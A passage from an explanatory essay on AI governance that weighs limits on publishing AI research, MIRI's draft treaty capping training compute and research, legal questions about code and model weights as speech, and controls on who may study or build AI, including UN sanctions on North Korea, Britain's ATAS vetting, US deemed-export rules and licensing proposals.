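Delaying publication is useful only if attackers would gain more from the knowledge than defenders would. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2019) argue that attackers gain less from a publication if they would have discovered the same thing anyway, and that defenders gain more if an adequate defence is possible and the publication helps them build it.

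Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a popular program. Attackers would find it themselves after twelve months, and the program's maker could fix it within three months of hearing about it. If the researcher publishes at once, attackers have three months to use the flaw. If she tells nobody, users are safe for a year and then exposed until someone notices the attacks and writes a fix. Publishing may well be better. (Telling only the maker first would be better still.)

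Suppose a researcher finds a way to imitate anyone's voice that forgers would have discovered on their own a year later. If listeners have no reliable way to tell an imitation from the real voice, publishing the method gives forgers an extra year to use it and their victims little except a warning.

Computer security experts have long argued about when to disclose software flaws, and disclosure often favours defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe warn AI researchers not to assume the same of their own field. A company can fix a software flaw on millions of computers in days, but nobody can similarly fix people's tendency to believe a familiar voice. Software fixes may also become less reliable as a defence, since an open-weight model has already turned fixes for Firefox into attacks before users received them.

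The framework helps people identify which facts to debate, but they still have to find those facts, and researchers rarely know how soon someone else will make the same discovery. The framework is also harder to apply to a more efficient way of training models, because it makes everyone's models cheaper, including those that attackers and defenders use.

MIRI's researchers expect at least one AI-enabled danger to arrive before an adequate defence, and they think nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligence. If they are right, any method that brings superintelligence closer does more harm than good, whoever reads about it. People who consider superintelligence remote will mostly see the benefits that would be lost by banning research.

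### MIRI's draft agreement

The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 would start with the United States and China and then try to include all other countries. The two governments would form an Executive Council and make its main decisions by consensus. A technical body would run inspections and could immediately change some limits in an emergency, but these changes would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved them.

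The main limits are as follows:

| Activity | Size | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Training a new model | 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| Training a new model | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban |
| Further training of an existing model | Above 10²³ FLOP | Ban |
| Keeping AI chips together | More than 16 H100-equivalents | Only at declared sites open to inspectors |

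At nanochat's price per FLOP, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs about $1.8 million, so the ban would cover far more than the most expensive projects. Training DeepSeek's V4-Pro took nearly ten times the permitted compute. Scher and colleagues set the limit this low because nobody can predict exactly when a model becomes dangerous, and because methods will probably improve before any treaty takes effect.

The limit on chips is much lower than the American limit on remote access, which is about 758 H100s. Scher and colleagues chose 16 because of how long a secret training run would take. An H100 performs about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second with 8-bit values. If the chips average half their peak speed, 16 of them deliver:

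16 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second

Sixteen H100s would take about a week to complete a run of 10²² FLOP and two years to complete one of 10²⁴, so someone with that many unmonitored chips could easily reach the lower threshold, but reaching the upper one would be impractical. The chips cost around $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would break the rule by accident. The researchers admit that inspectors may struggle to find clusters of fewer than 100 chips.

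A developer who wanted to train a model between the two thresholds would have to submit all its code and data. Inspectors from the United States and China would then visit the site, and either country could refuse. The developer could use only methods on an approved list. The technical body could allow larger runs for purposes it considered safe, such as medicine or self-driving cars.

People could still use existing AI services, and companies could keep ownership of their chips. Existing open-weight models would also remain in circulation because nobody can recall them. The separate limit on further training is meant to stop people from making those models much more powerful.

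The treaty would have no end date, and the halt might last for decades. A country leaving the treaty would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters. Members could respond to a violation first with sanctions, then with sabotage and, as a last resort, with military strikes on data centres.

### Which research would the treaty ban?

The treaty would restrict four kinds of research:

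- ways of training general-purpose models that would greatly raise their capabilities or cut the compute they need
- training methods that would let developers work outside monitored sites or get around the limits
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

A division of the technical body would decide which projects to ban and which to allow under monitoring. Governments would have to stop people from funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing banned research. Work on a particular application, such as diagnosing disease or modelling the climate, would remain legal if it did not advance general capabilities.

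The ban targets new methods and would not remove existing textbooks or code, so a student could still learn how to train a Transformer. But the start-ups that train models with chips on different continents would probably have to stop, because their research makes large training runs harder to detect.

Other cases are less clear. The contributors to nanochat's leaderboard compete to train a model like GPT-2 more cheaply. Each improvement is tiny, and the model is harmless. But a series of improvements could cut training costs dramatically, and some might also work on larger models. Officials would have to decide whether to allow the project, monitor it or ban it, and their decision could change as the field changed.

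Scher and colleagues admit that their plan has serious drawbacks. The world would give up useful AI, the United States would lose its lead, inspectors might leak secrets, and companies and investors would lose money. Governments could misuse their new powers over chips and researchers. The numerical limits are guesses, and the draft's definition of AI may be too broad. Scher and colleagues also accept that no government is ready to sign such a treaty, and they suggest starting with smaller steps, such as sharing information about AI projects. They justify the full plan by weighing its drawbacks against even a 10% chance of human extinction.

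The case therefore depends heavily on that estimate of the danger. Many other policies would be easier to defend if the aim were to reduce fraud or slow cyber attacks. A decades-long ban on research makes sense only if the alternative is much worse and no milder policy would prevent it.

### Finding forbidden research

A research ban is harder to check than a limit on chips, because a person can think about an algorithm without leaving any trace. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, a workshop paper from June, lists 28 possible ways to monitor compliance, in four groups:

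| Target | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, search warrants |
| Declared organisations | 12 | Resident auditors, code review, checks before publication |
| Known AI chips | 5 | Review of training code, data and model use |
| Spread of knowledge and models | 3 | Better protection of algorithms and data |

Whistleblowers are among the most promising ways to detect secret AI research, and relying on them requires little new technology. Scher suggests following the example of a US Securities and Exchange Commission programme that pays informants 10–30% of the penalties their information leads to. It has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Researchers in a secret AI project might also come forward because they fear the technology they are building. The draft treaty offers asylum to whistleblowers whose own government runs the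 project, and to their families. Large rewards might also help, but some countries would see them as payments for betrayal.

For organisations that work openly, Scher suggests full-time resident auditors. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. An auditor at an AI company would have a harder job, because deciding whether a piece of code contains a forbidden idea takes expert judgement, whereas reactor instruments give readings. A company might also fear that a foreign auditor would take its secrets home. AI software could review the code instead and report only suspected violations, but inspectors would need to know that it had been given all the code and that nobody had fooled it.

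Governments could also require researchers to send their results to officials before publication. Similar rules already exist for nuclear weapons design, and a 1951 American law lets the government block publication of patent applications that affect national security. Scher notes that AI researchers often work in public code repositories, so those doing high-risk work would have to change their habits well before writing a paper.

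Reviewers would sometimes fail to recognize important research. "Attention Is All You Need" introduced the Transformer in 2017 as a design for machine translation. To see its importance, a reviewer would have had to foresee that the same design would later underlie most general-purpose AI, even though its advantage was smaller in small models. A cautious reviewer who blocked every paper that might prove as important would also block a great deal of harmless work. The review would also cover only the papers that researchers submitted.

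Scher also proposes using the limits on compute to help enforce the research ban. Someone who discovers a better method on a small, secret cluster might still need a large, monitored one to train a powerful model with it. Inspectors could review the training code there for undeclared methods. This would stop the developer from using the discovery on the known chips, even if the research had escaped notice. It would not help against a large secret data centre, which Scher considers the hardest problem.

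### Could a ban slow progress?

Researchers often need only a little compute to develop a new method. Scher cites a study by Barnett of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of the innovations needed fewer than 8 H100-equivalents, and MIRI's treaty would leave twice that amount unmonitored. Scher knows of no way to find all clusters of that size. If the two models are typical, researchers could continue much important work without using a monitored site.

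Many ideas that look good in small experiments fail in larger ones. Researchers have to use more chips to find out which ideas work, and that would make the researchers easier to detect. Past small experiments may also have relied on larger ones more than it appears, since companies and universities freely tested one another's ideas at larger scale at the time.

The number of people with the skills for frontier AI research is also limited. Scher and colleagues counted 2,708 names on the papers and announcements of six leading models, and estimated that about 5,000 researchers work at top AI companies. Major AI conferences have about 70,000 attendees. Overall, they estimate that tens of thousands of people could contribute to frontier research. Governments could keep track of that many, although millions more have basic technical knowledge and some of them could learn to do frontier research.

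Most researchers would presumably obey the law, and investors would stop paying for work that could send them to prison. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to 1–10% of its previous level. He calls this estimate speculative, and it depends on how seriously people take the threat of punishment.

If effort fell to 10% and progress slowed in proportion, the yearly improvement in efficiency would fall from threefold to about 12%:

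3⁰·¹ ≈ 1.12

The hundredfold gain in the earlier example would then take 42 years instead of 4.2. Progress might slow less than that, because the remaining researchers could be unusually able or committed and would still have decades of published work to build on. A single new approach to AI could also matter more than many small improvements.

AI agents make the estimate even less certain. If they learn to do most AI research, a secret project may need only chips and a capable model, and inspectors will no longer learn much from counting human experts. Agents are also easy to copy and hard to find, but governments could monitor machines closely with fewer legal and moral objections than they would face for monitoring people.

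### Objections to restricting research

A ban would take away much of what researchers now regard as academic freedom. They could no longer study some subjects, discuss them with students or publish their findings. They might also avoid legal work near the boundary, since officials could change the rules and the penalties might be severe. Scientists have occasionally accepted such limits voluntarily. At a conference in Asilomar, California, in 1975, biologists agreed to avoid certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different organisms). But that agreement covered only particular experiments, whereas MIRI proposes criminal law for broad areas of a field.

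Monitoring would also reach into researchers' private lives. Scher's list includes interviews, lie detectors, undercover operations and software that records what employees do on their work devices. He accepts that governments could use these powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research, but he and his colleagues reply that superintelligence could give one to ten people unprecedented power, which might be worse for freedom than a treaty. This is a serious answer if someone is about to build such a system, but otherwise people would live under surveillance for decades to prevent something that was not imminent.

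The ban could also hold back safety research. Scher and colleagues want to use the halt to work out how to control advanced AI, and their draft allows exceptions for safety evaluations. But researchers would have to do that work mostly on existing models, which may not behave like more capable ones. Many safety experiments also involve changing how a model is trained. The *Deep Ignorance* team probably used more than 10²² FLOP to train each model for testing its data filter, so under the treaty it would have needed approval from both countries and could have used only methods on the official list.

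Countries that refuse to sign are perhaps the greatest practical difficulty. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped, another country might catch up in a couple of years. Members could refuse to sell such a country chips, but they couldn't easily stop its researchers from publishing papers that anyone could read, including people in member countries who wanted to break the ban.

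Nuclear treaties have had the same problem. India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea joined but later left. The treaty probably still kept the number of nuclear powers down. MIRI's plan leaves less room for failure because MIRI thinks even one superintelligence could kill everyone. The plan therefore includes military force, which would create a risk of war if two countries disagreed about what a data centre was doing.

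### Does American law treat code and weights as speech?

A ban on publishing AI research would also face legal challenges in the United States. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are orders that block speech before it occurs. A treaty would not remove this difficulty, because it cannot override constitutional rights.

A scientific paper has strong protection because it plainly communicates ideas. Source code has some protection too. The court in Bernstein's case called his program speech partly because programmers write and read source code in a language people can understand. But code also makes a computer do something. In 2001 an appeals court treated a program that unlocked DVDs as speech but still upheld an order against posting it, because the order targeted what the program did.

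A model's weights are billions of numbers that nobody writes by hand or can read as an argument, which is a good reason to treat them as a tool. The Lawfare article that describes Bernstein's case argues against a general right to distribute them. There is still a case for protection, because a researcher who shares weights may be sharing a scientific finding. Shevlane points out that the best description of a model is the model itself.

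Another Lawfare article goes further and argues that language models have a claim to be "pure speech" because they are models of human expression. Rules on them would then face strict scrutiny, the most demanding test in American free-speech law. A government would have to show that it had a compelling reason for the rule and that the rule restricted no more speech than necessary.

Others doubt that a model's answers are anyone's speech. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* gives the example of a chatbot that names Paul as the best Beatle, an opinion that neither its user nor anyone at OpenAI has to share. Some laws on weights or outputs could still be unconstitutional, according to the article. The legal scholar Peter Salib compares outputs to tools that help people speak or listen, such as loudspeakers. The government can regulate loudspeakers more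 easily than speeches, but its power to do so is still limited.

These distinctions fit MIRI's plan poorly. A paper on a more efficient training method probably has the strongest protection, although it may do more to weaken compute limits than any single set of weights. The weights of a dangerous model have a weaker claim to protection, so American courts would probably let a government restrict the release of models more readily than the publication of methods.

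### What a lawful licence would need

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that lawmakers should not wait for courts to decide whether weights are speech. If a government requires a licence to publish weights, it should build in First Amendment protections anyway, so that the law has a better chance of surviving however the courts rule.

The Supreme Court described the main procedural protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. The Court held that such a board must decide quickly. To ban a film, the board must go to court and prove its case, and the court must rule promptly. Courts have also rejected licensing schemes that let officials refuse permission without clear standards.

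For AI, this might mean that a developer submits a model before release and an agency has, say, 60 days to test it. The law would state in advance which capabilities justify a refusal, such as substantially helping a beginner make a biological weapon. If the agency found one, it would have to prove the danger to a judge and could not leave the application unanswered. The law should also exempt small or weak models, since requiring a licence for every fine-tuned model on Hugging Face would restrict far more than the danger justifies.

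Even this modest scheme would be hard to run. Sixty days may be too short to find out what people could do with a model after further training, and judges would have to assess secret evidence about weapons. A longer review might be more accurate but harder to defend as a brief delay.

A permanent ban on publishing certain research would need much stronger justification, because quick decisions and a right of appeal would not narrow it. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025) examines the constitutional limits on both licensing models and classifying research. MIRI, which published the analysis, calls it a starting point because the subject lies outside the team's expertise.

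The government has more freedom when it decides which research to fund. It could refuse to pay for work on more efficient training, or require researchers who accept its money to submit papers for review. University laboratories that accepted this condition might lose the fundamental research exclusion from export controls. Companies that pay for their own research, which do most of the work at the frontier, could ignore the condition.

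## Controlling who may study or build AI

A government that cannot keep a method secret may still try to control who learns it in depth or uses it. It can limit who may study certain subjects at university, as the UN Security Council and Britain have done. It can limit which foreigners may see controlled technology, as American export law does even inside the United States, for example when a foreign employee opens a confidential file. It can also require a licence to build the most advanced systems, as several prominent people proposed in 2023, which would affect companies planning large training runs.

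### The UN limits on training North Koreans

In March 2016, after a North Korean nuclear test and rocket launch, the Security Council adopted resolution 2270. According to the United Nations summary of the meeting, member states must prevent specialised teaching of North Korean nationals in subjects that could contribute to the country's sensitive nuclear activities or nuclear weapon delivery systems. The duty covers teaching on a state's territory and teaching by its nationals anywhere, so neither a German university nor a German engineer in Pyongyang may train a North Korean in advanced rocket engineering.

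The subjects include "advanced computer simulation and related computer sciences". Resolution 2321, which the Council adopted that November, added five branches of engineering and materials science and suspended most scientific and technical cooperation. A combined list written for member states, reproduced by the online legal collection Better Regulation, does not name AI. A course on simulating a missile's flight with neural networks would clearly count. A general introduction to machine learning is harder to classify, because the ban applies only to subjects that could help with nuclear weapons or their delivery.

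Kim Kwang Hyok, who directs the AI institute at Kim Il Sung University, said in July 2025 that AI was "a core area under UN Security Council sanctions" and that cooperation therefore faced significant obstacles (The Moscow Times, 2025). In the same interview, he said North Korea was sending students, interns and researchers to Russia and other countries. KBS World's *Nordkorea entsendet KI-Forschende nach Russland* also reports his complaint that sanctions keep the country from using the world's research findings. This complaint is hard to believe for published papers, but more plausible for supervision, conferences and equipment.

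Published research gives a rough idea of what has happened since the ban. *North Korea's International Network for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), published by 38 North, an American website that analyses North Korea, searched a database of academic literature for about 800 technical terms. It found 161 papers with North Korean authors between 2017 and 2023, out of more than 2.5 million worldwide, placing the country 145th of 160. Co-authors came from at least 12 countries, and around 70 of the papers had Chinese co-authors. One 2019 paper, on reading printed Chinese characters, had a co-author at the South Korean campus of an American university.

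The ban did not end cooperation, but the count is weak evidence of how much it prevented. The count starts after the ban, so there is no earlier figure to compare it with. It leaves out North Korea's own journals and includes papers that merely use a common statistical method. Some joint papers may also come from projects that began before the ban. One from 2017, on controlling electric motors with a neural network, had the same authors and some of the same Chinese funding as a 2016 paper. Not all the work is harmless, since an earlier survey, 38 North's *North Korea's Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), found studies on wargaming and surveillance.

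Teaching bans also miss people who learn at work. North Korea earns foreign currency by placing IT workers in remote jobs under false identities. 38 North's *North Korea's Integration of AI Across Cyber, Economic, and Military Domains* (2026) reports that some of them look for jobs at AI companies, where they get training and access to the employer's technology. Employers cannot apply a rule about North Koreans to applicants they do not know are North Korean. An investigator watched one of these workers interview with an AI company and attract interest from about 20 other companies offering AI development roles on the same day. The account comes from the investigator's unpublished notes, and it is evidence that this happens but not of how often.

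Enforcement has become harder too. In March 2024 Russia vetoed renewing the mandate of the experts who monitored the sanctions, according to *Strategic Opportunism*, a study of the alliance between Russia and North Korea by the Polish institute PISM. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *North Korea steps up on several fronts* says that North Korea wants to send students to Russian universities for nuclear and other high-technology subjects. Russia recorded 7,887 North Koreans entering as students in 2024, but NK News' *North Korea-Russia migration surge points to covert military and labor moves* reports suspicions that Pyongyang uses student visas to send labourers, so the number is a poor measure of how many came to study. Better evidence of academic contact comes from a conference in Russia in June 2026, where researchers from Kim Chaek University of Technology presented a method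 for spotting small objects in aerial images, according to Albeu's *North Korea launches its first AI chatbot, strictly limiting its use*.

Kim Il Sung University showed its chatbot, Fountain of Wisdom, at an exhibition in October 2026. Tom's Hardware's *North Korea shows off new 'Fountain of Wisdom' AI chatbot* says it is unclear whether the university trained the underlying model itself. It more likely adapted an open-weight model such as Google's Gemma or Alibaba's Qwen, according to New Atlas' *North Korea launches its own chatbot known as Fountain of Wisdom*. If so, the developers needed some skill in fine-tuning, which they could have learned from free material without being taught by a foreign university.

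North Korea is still far from the frontier. In *North Korea's AI is reshaping nuclear deterrence*, political scientist Kim Sang-bae blames a lack of advanced chips, data and electricity. He also notes that the country reportedly uses older processors and consumer graphics cards for tasks such as tracking targets. The hardware shortage probably holds North Korea back more than the ban on teaching does, although a ban that kept researchers away from experienced supervisors would most harm work that nobody writes up.

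### Britain's vetting of students and researchers

Britain checks applicants individually through its Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS), which requires many foreign researchers and postgraduate students to get a security certificate before they start work in a sensitive field. The scheme is meant to keep knowledge out of programmes for weapons of mass destruction and advanced conventional weapons. Explaining it to Parliament in January 2026, the Foreign Office minister Seema Malhotra said that "once sensitive knowledge is shared, it cannot be recovered" (Hansard, 2026).

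The *Immigration Rules Appendix ATAS* lists artificial intelligence by name, along with computer science and software engineering. The ATAS requirement applies to doctorates, research master's degrees and research jobs in these fields. It does not apply to taught master's degrees in AI, although it does apply to taught degrees in physics and several kinds of engineering. Citizens of 38 countries, including the United States, Japan, South Korea and the members of the EU, are exempt, but Chinese and Indian citizens are not.

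Applicants describe their studies, publications, funding and proposed research, and name two referees. Officials check this against academic and other records. Refused applicants can appeal, or wait 90 days before applying again for the same research at the same institution, according to the government's guidance, *Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS)*.

The scheme concentrates on research, which gives people knowledge that a free course cannot. A doctoral student sees experiments that fail, learns from a supervisor's judgement and may read code months before anyone publishes it. But the rules have some odd gaps. They cover only employers that also hold a licence to sponsor foreign students, which most AI companies have no reason to hold. So someone who fails the check for a university post could, in principle, do similar research at a company. Researchers on a Global Talent visa, which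 is for people with exceptional ability, also do not need a certificate for their jobs.

A professor quoted in Times Higher Education's *Overseas researchers in limbo over UK security clearance delays* called the UK's list of subjects requiring clearance arbitrary because it includes computer science but not statistics. Machine learning draws on both, and a student could work on much the same methods in either department.

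Applications rose from about 17,000 in 2017 to about 35,000 in 2025, according to Malhotra. The Foreign Office gave a slightly higher figure, nearly 40,000 a year, and said it had refused about 3% in 2024. Times Higher Education's *'Serious failings' in UK security checks on researchers* (2026) reports both numbers. A 3% refusal rate would mean between 1,050 and 1,200 refusals a year. An earlier report, relayed in Slashdot's *1,100 Scientists and Students Barred From UK Amid China Crackdown*, suggests that most of those refused at Oxford, Cambridge and Imperial College were Chinese academics. The Foreign Office would not give a breakdown by nationality.

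None of these figures separates AI from fields such as chemistry or aerospace, so they cannot show how many AI researchers the scheme has turned away. They also don't show what the rejected applicants did next. Refusing a harmless applicant loses Britain a researcher. A refusal does protect British research from someone who would have passed it to a foreign army, but it achieves little if that person finds an equally good supervisor in another country.

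### A foreign researcher in an American laboratory

American export law regulates what a foreign researcher may see while in the United States, but it does not vet students before a course begins. Under the deemed-export rule, showing her controlled technology or source code counts as exporting it to her own country, even if she never leaves.

Suppose an American company hires a machine-learning researcher who is a Chinese citizen on a temporary work visa. The company first has to establish her legal status. If she had permanent residence or refugee status in the United States, she would not count as a foreign person, and her colleagues could show her anything they could show an American. Since she has neither, the company looks at her most recent citizenship or permanent residence. If she had since become a Canadian citizen, releasing technology to her would count as an export to Canada,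 even though she was born in China.

The company then has to classify what she will work with. On the government's visa form for many skilled workers, it must state whether it needs an export licence to release technology to her. The answers vary even within one project:

| What she sees | Does the company need a licence? |
|---|---|
| Published papers, public code and open weights | No, because export controls do not cover them |
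| Unfinished research that the team is free to publish and intends to | Generally no |
| A compiled program, without its source code | No, because the deemed-export rule covers only source code and technology |
| The company's secret training code | Only if the code, its use or its recipient falls under a control that applies to China |
| A supplier's secret manufacturing process that needs a licence for China | Yes |

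If a colleague draws the supplier's process on a whiteboard in a meeting, the technology has been released to the researcher watching, even though no one sent her a file. Without a licence, the company must keep her out of such meetings and block her access to the relevant folders, though she can still work on the rest of the project. If the government refuses the licence, the company can keep her on unrestricted work, but it may decide that hiring someone else would have been simpler.

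The rule suits secrets that a company can lock up, but it does much less to control the spread of general skill in training models. American controls have focused on chips and chipmaking equipment, so a foreign researcher may lawfully learn a great deal about running a large training job and take that experience home. The government can go further in a particular case, as it did in June 2026 when it barred Anthropic's foreign employees from two of the company's models.

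### Senator Hawley's bill

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, proposed a much broader separation in January 2025, days after DeepSeek's R1 model became famous. His Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act would ban imports of AI technology and intellectual property from China and exports of them to China. It would also ban Americans from doing AI research in China or with a range of Chinese institutions, and from investing in Chinese AI development.

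Hawley's bill would impose restrictions based on the country involved, whereas export licensing depends on whether a particular item is sensitive. An American professor who wrote a paper with a colleague at a Chinese university on the list could break the law even if both intended to publish everything. Critics pointed out that the bill's import ban could also make downloading DeepSeek's weights a crime. The bill would extend the penalties for violating export law to imports, and wilful violations carry up to 20 years in prison.

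The Senate sent the bill to a committee, and Congress has not passed it. The bill will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in January 2027, although Hawley could reintroduce it.

The bill would probably have done little to slow Chinese laboratories in the short run. More than half of the DeepSeek researchers whose careers Zegart and Johnston could trace had never worked or studied outside China. Chinese researchers could also have kept reading American papers, because a ban on collaboration does not make published work secret. American universities and companies would have been the most certain to obey, and they would have had to give up Chinese partners and models.

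### The 2023 proposals for licensing developers

Licences would apply to AI developers of any nationality. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a US Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency to license any AI effort "above a certain scale of capabilities". The agency could revoke the licence of a developer that broke safety standards. He wanted to exempt small companies and open-source projects below that scale.

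Two months later Markus Anderljung and many co-authors, including some at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, published *Frontier AI Regulation*. They saw three difficulties in regulating the most capable models. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse of deployed models, and capabilities spread quickly through theft, imitation or open release. Ordinary rules on use may come too late to deal with these problems.

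Their plan had three parts. Experts and officials would first develop safety standards, such as testing for dangerous capabilities and letting outsiders examine a model. Developers would then have to register and report enough information for regulators to anticipate developments. Finally, governments would need a way to make companies meet the standards, which could start with voluntary commitments and progress to a regulator that could impose fines. The strictest option was to require a licence to release a frontier model, or even to train one.

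Unlike a fine, a licence lets the regulator act before any harm occurs. If a company needs permission to train a model, officials can stop the run before the weights exist. If it needs permission only to release the model, officials can examine the finished system, but thieves may already have copied it. Either way, the burden of proof shifts from the regulator to the company, which must show in advance that it is careful.

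Anderljung and colleagues accepted that a licensing system could slow useful work and that large companies might shape it to their advantage. Altman later changed his position, telling another Senate committee in May 2025 that requiring government approval before a company could release a powerful model would be "disastrous" for American leadership.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's objections

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also reject the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons, argued against licences in a 2023 essay for AI as Normal Technology, *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. Their first objection is that licences would be hard to enforce, because malicious developers could ignore the requirement and train models anyway. A government could make data centres report large customers, but as training became cheaper it would have to monitor more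 and more data centres, and it would need the cooperation of every country that had them.

Their example is Falcon, one of the best open-weight language models of the time. Its developer used 384 Nvidia A100 chips for 60 days, and renting one such chip cost between $1.44 and $4.10 an hour:

384 × 60 × 24 = 552,960 chip-hours

552,960 × $1.44 ≈ $796,000

552,960 × $4.10 ≈ $2.27 million

Narayanan and Kapoor put the cost at under $1 million, which fits only the lower part of this range. They note that customers who rent in bulk usually pay less. Thousands of companies could afford even $2.27 million, so the exact price hardly affects their point.

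Falcon is a weaker counterexample to licensing only frontier models. An A100 can perform about 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If the chips averaged 40% of that speed, training took about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly 1/80 of the usual estimate for GPT-4 and 1/400 of California's threshold. A licensing system of the kind Altman described could have exempted Falcon.

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that requiring a licence only above a high compute threshold might be more feasible. But they argue that it would still need extraordinary government powers unless every capable developer complied voluntarily, and that it would gain "a few years" at most. They cite image recognition, where the compute needed to train a program to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. That is about 1.7-fold a year, slower than most estimates for language models. The value of a few years' delay depends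 on whether anyone uses the time to prepare.

Criminals ignore many licensing rules, but this is a weaker objection to licensing AI than it seems, because such rules still govern businesses with offices, bank accounts and customers. A company that needs thousands of chips and hundreds of engineers would find it hard to train a frontier model illegally. Licensing fails much more clearly against someone who adapts a downloaded model at home.

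In the rest of the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor warn that licensing could concentrate power in a few companies. If only a few have licences, thousands of products may depend on the same model, and a single security flaw will affect all of them. A job applicant rejected by one company's software may face the same software at every other company and never get an interview. The licensed developers would have great influence over what chatbots may say and, through millions of conversations, over what people think. They could also use their official status to dismiss critics as outsiders who lack expertise. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather have many universities, companies and non-profit groups build and test advanced models.

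These dangers are real, but a licence would not be their only cause. Training costs already limit development of the most advanced models to a few companies, and Narayanan and Kapoor observe that a few firms were set to take most of the profits even without licences. A licence would increase this concentration if only the largest companies could afford to comply. It might do little harm to competition if it applied only to companies already spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a model, though they might then lobby for a lower threshold to keep smaller rivals out.

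### What the American states passed instead

The states that have since passed laws on frontier models do not require a licence. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, places its heaviest duties on developers that pass its compute threshold and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, but they do not need permission to train or release a model.

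New York's RAISE Act takes much the same approach and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers must publish their safety procedures and report incidents to the state within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 also places its duties on large developers. None of the three laws licenses individual programmers or researchers, or limits who may study AI.

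| | Licence, as proposed in 2023 | State laws on frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Developers above a set scale | Developers above a set scale, mostly large companies |
| Before training or release | Wait for permission | Publish safety information |
| If the regulator has doubts | Refuse or withdraw permission | Investigate and seek a fine |
| People who fine-tune a small model | No duties | No duties |

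The laws avoid several of Narayanan and Kapoor's objections. A new company can train a smaller model without hiring lawyers, and a regulator cannot keep competitors out by refusing them a licence. But officials have less power in an emergency. If a company publishes an alarming test result and then releases the weights, the state may be able to fine it for breaking its own plan, but nobody can take the weights back.

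Neither approach covers the hidden developer cited in the argument against AI regulation. A student using a rented chip has no duties under SB 53 and would have needed no licence under Altman's plan.

### Lost researchers and false accusations

Limits on who may do research can damage it even when officials approve nearly everyone. Malhotra told Parliament that the government processes 98% of ATAS applications within its standard time of 30 working days. The other 2% is about 700 people a year. Wendy Chamberlain, the member of Parliament who called the debate, knew of delays of up to six months at the University of St Andrews, where about a tenth of the students who needed ATAS clearance had their start dates affected. Universities had told her that some researchers gave up and went to other countries, and that some large companies left joint projects because they could not wait (Parallel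 Parliament, 2026).

Delays can also hurt applicants personally. A Syrian academic at St Andrews was renewing his visa when his father died. He asked for permission to travel, but the funeral took place before he got an answer. He still wanted to go home to his family, but officials told him that if he left Britain he would have to restart both his visa and ATAS applications. The Foreign Office eventually approved him, and he was able to visit his mother and sister.

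Nationality is a crude guide to risk. It is easy to check, and some governments press their citizens abroad to share what they learn. But a rule based on citizenship burdens a dissident as much as an army engineer, and misses a citizen of an exempt country who is willing to sell secrets. Individual vetting is fairer if officials have good information and enough time to read it.

The American record gives reason to doubt such controls. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Fox in the Henhouse* argues that researchers with Defense Department funding have kept working with Chinese universities and laboratories that have public links to China's military. Such concerns have led to plans to vet professors with AI. But C4ISRNET's *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors' China ties* (2026) found errors in a House Republican report prepared with AI's help. The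 report named a state-backed laboratory in Wuhan as the sponsor of nine essays, but the laboratory had supported only one, which had no American authors or federal money. It also listed a paper by an author affiliated with the Chinese military as a project with Defense Department funding, although the paper had only cited work that the American military paid for.

Toby Smith of the Association of American Universities told C4ISRNET that people made the same kinds of mistakes under the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme that ran from 2018 to 2022, and that these led to inaccurate charges against researchers. Automated vetting could repeat such errors with thousands of researchers. Foreign scientists who hear of these errors may choose another country, and refusal figures would not include them.

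### Governments that want more people to learn AI

While some officials try to limit who learns advanced AI, others are trying to teach AI to as many people as possible. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Advancing Artificial Intelligence Education for American Youth*. It set up a White House task force and a national AI competition for students and teachers, and directed federal agencies to support teacher training and apprenticeships. Malhotra defended ATAS as part of a policy that also includes long-term funding for AI and attracting foreign talent.

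The two aims can coexist if governments keep the limits narrow. Teaching a schoolchild how a neural network works is very different from giving a researcher access to a company's unpublished training code. Britain makes roughly this distinction by vetting doctoral researchers in AI but not students on taught master's courses.

Wider education adds to the number of people who could adapt an open-weight model without any regulator knowing. It also produces the engineers who find security flaws, the auditors who can judge whether a developer's tests are meaningful, and the officials who write the rules. A government that restricted basic teaching would train fewer of these people, while anyone abroad could still take the free courses.

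## Regulating use and strengthening defences

If governments cannot stop AI methods and models from spreading, they can still punish harmful uses, no matter who built the model, and society can prepare so that attacks do less damage. Several critics of limits on developers recommend some mix of the two, though they worry about different dangers.

### Howard's case for regulating applications

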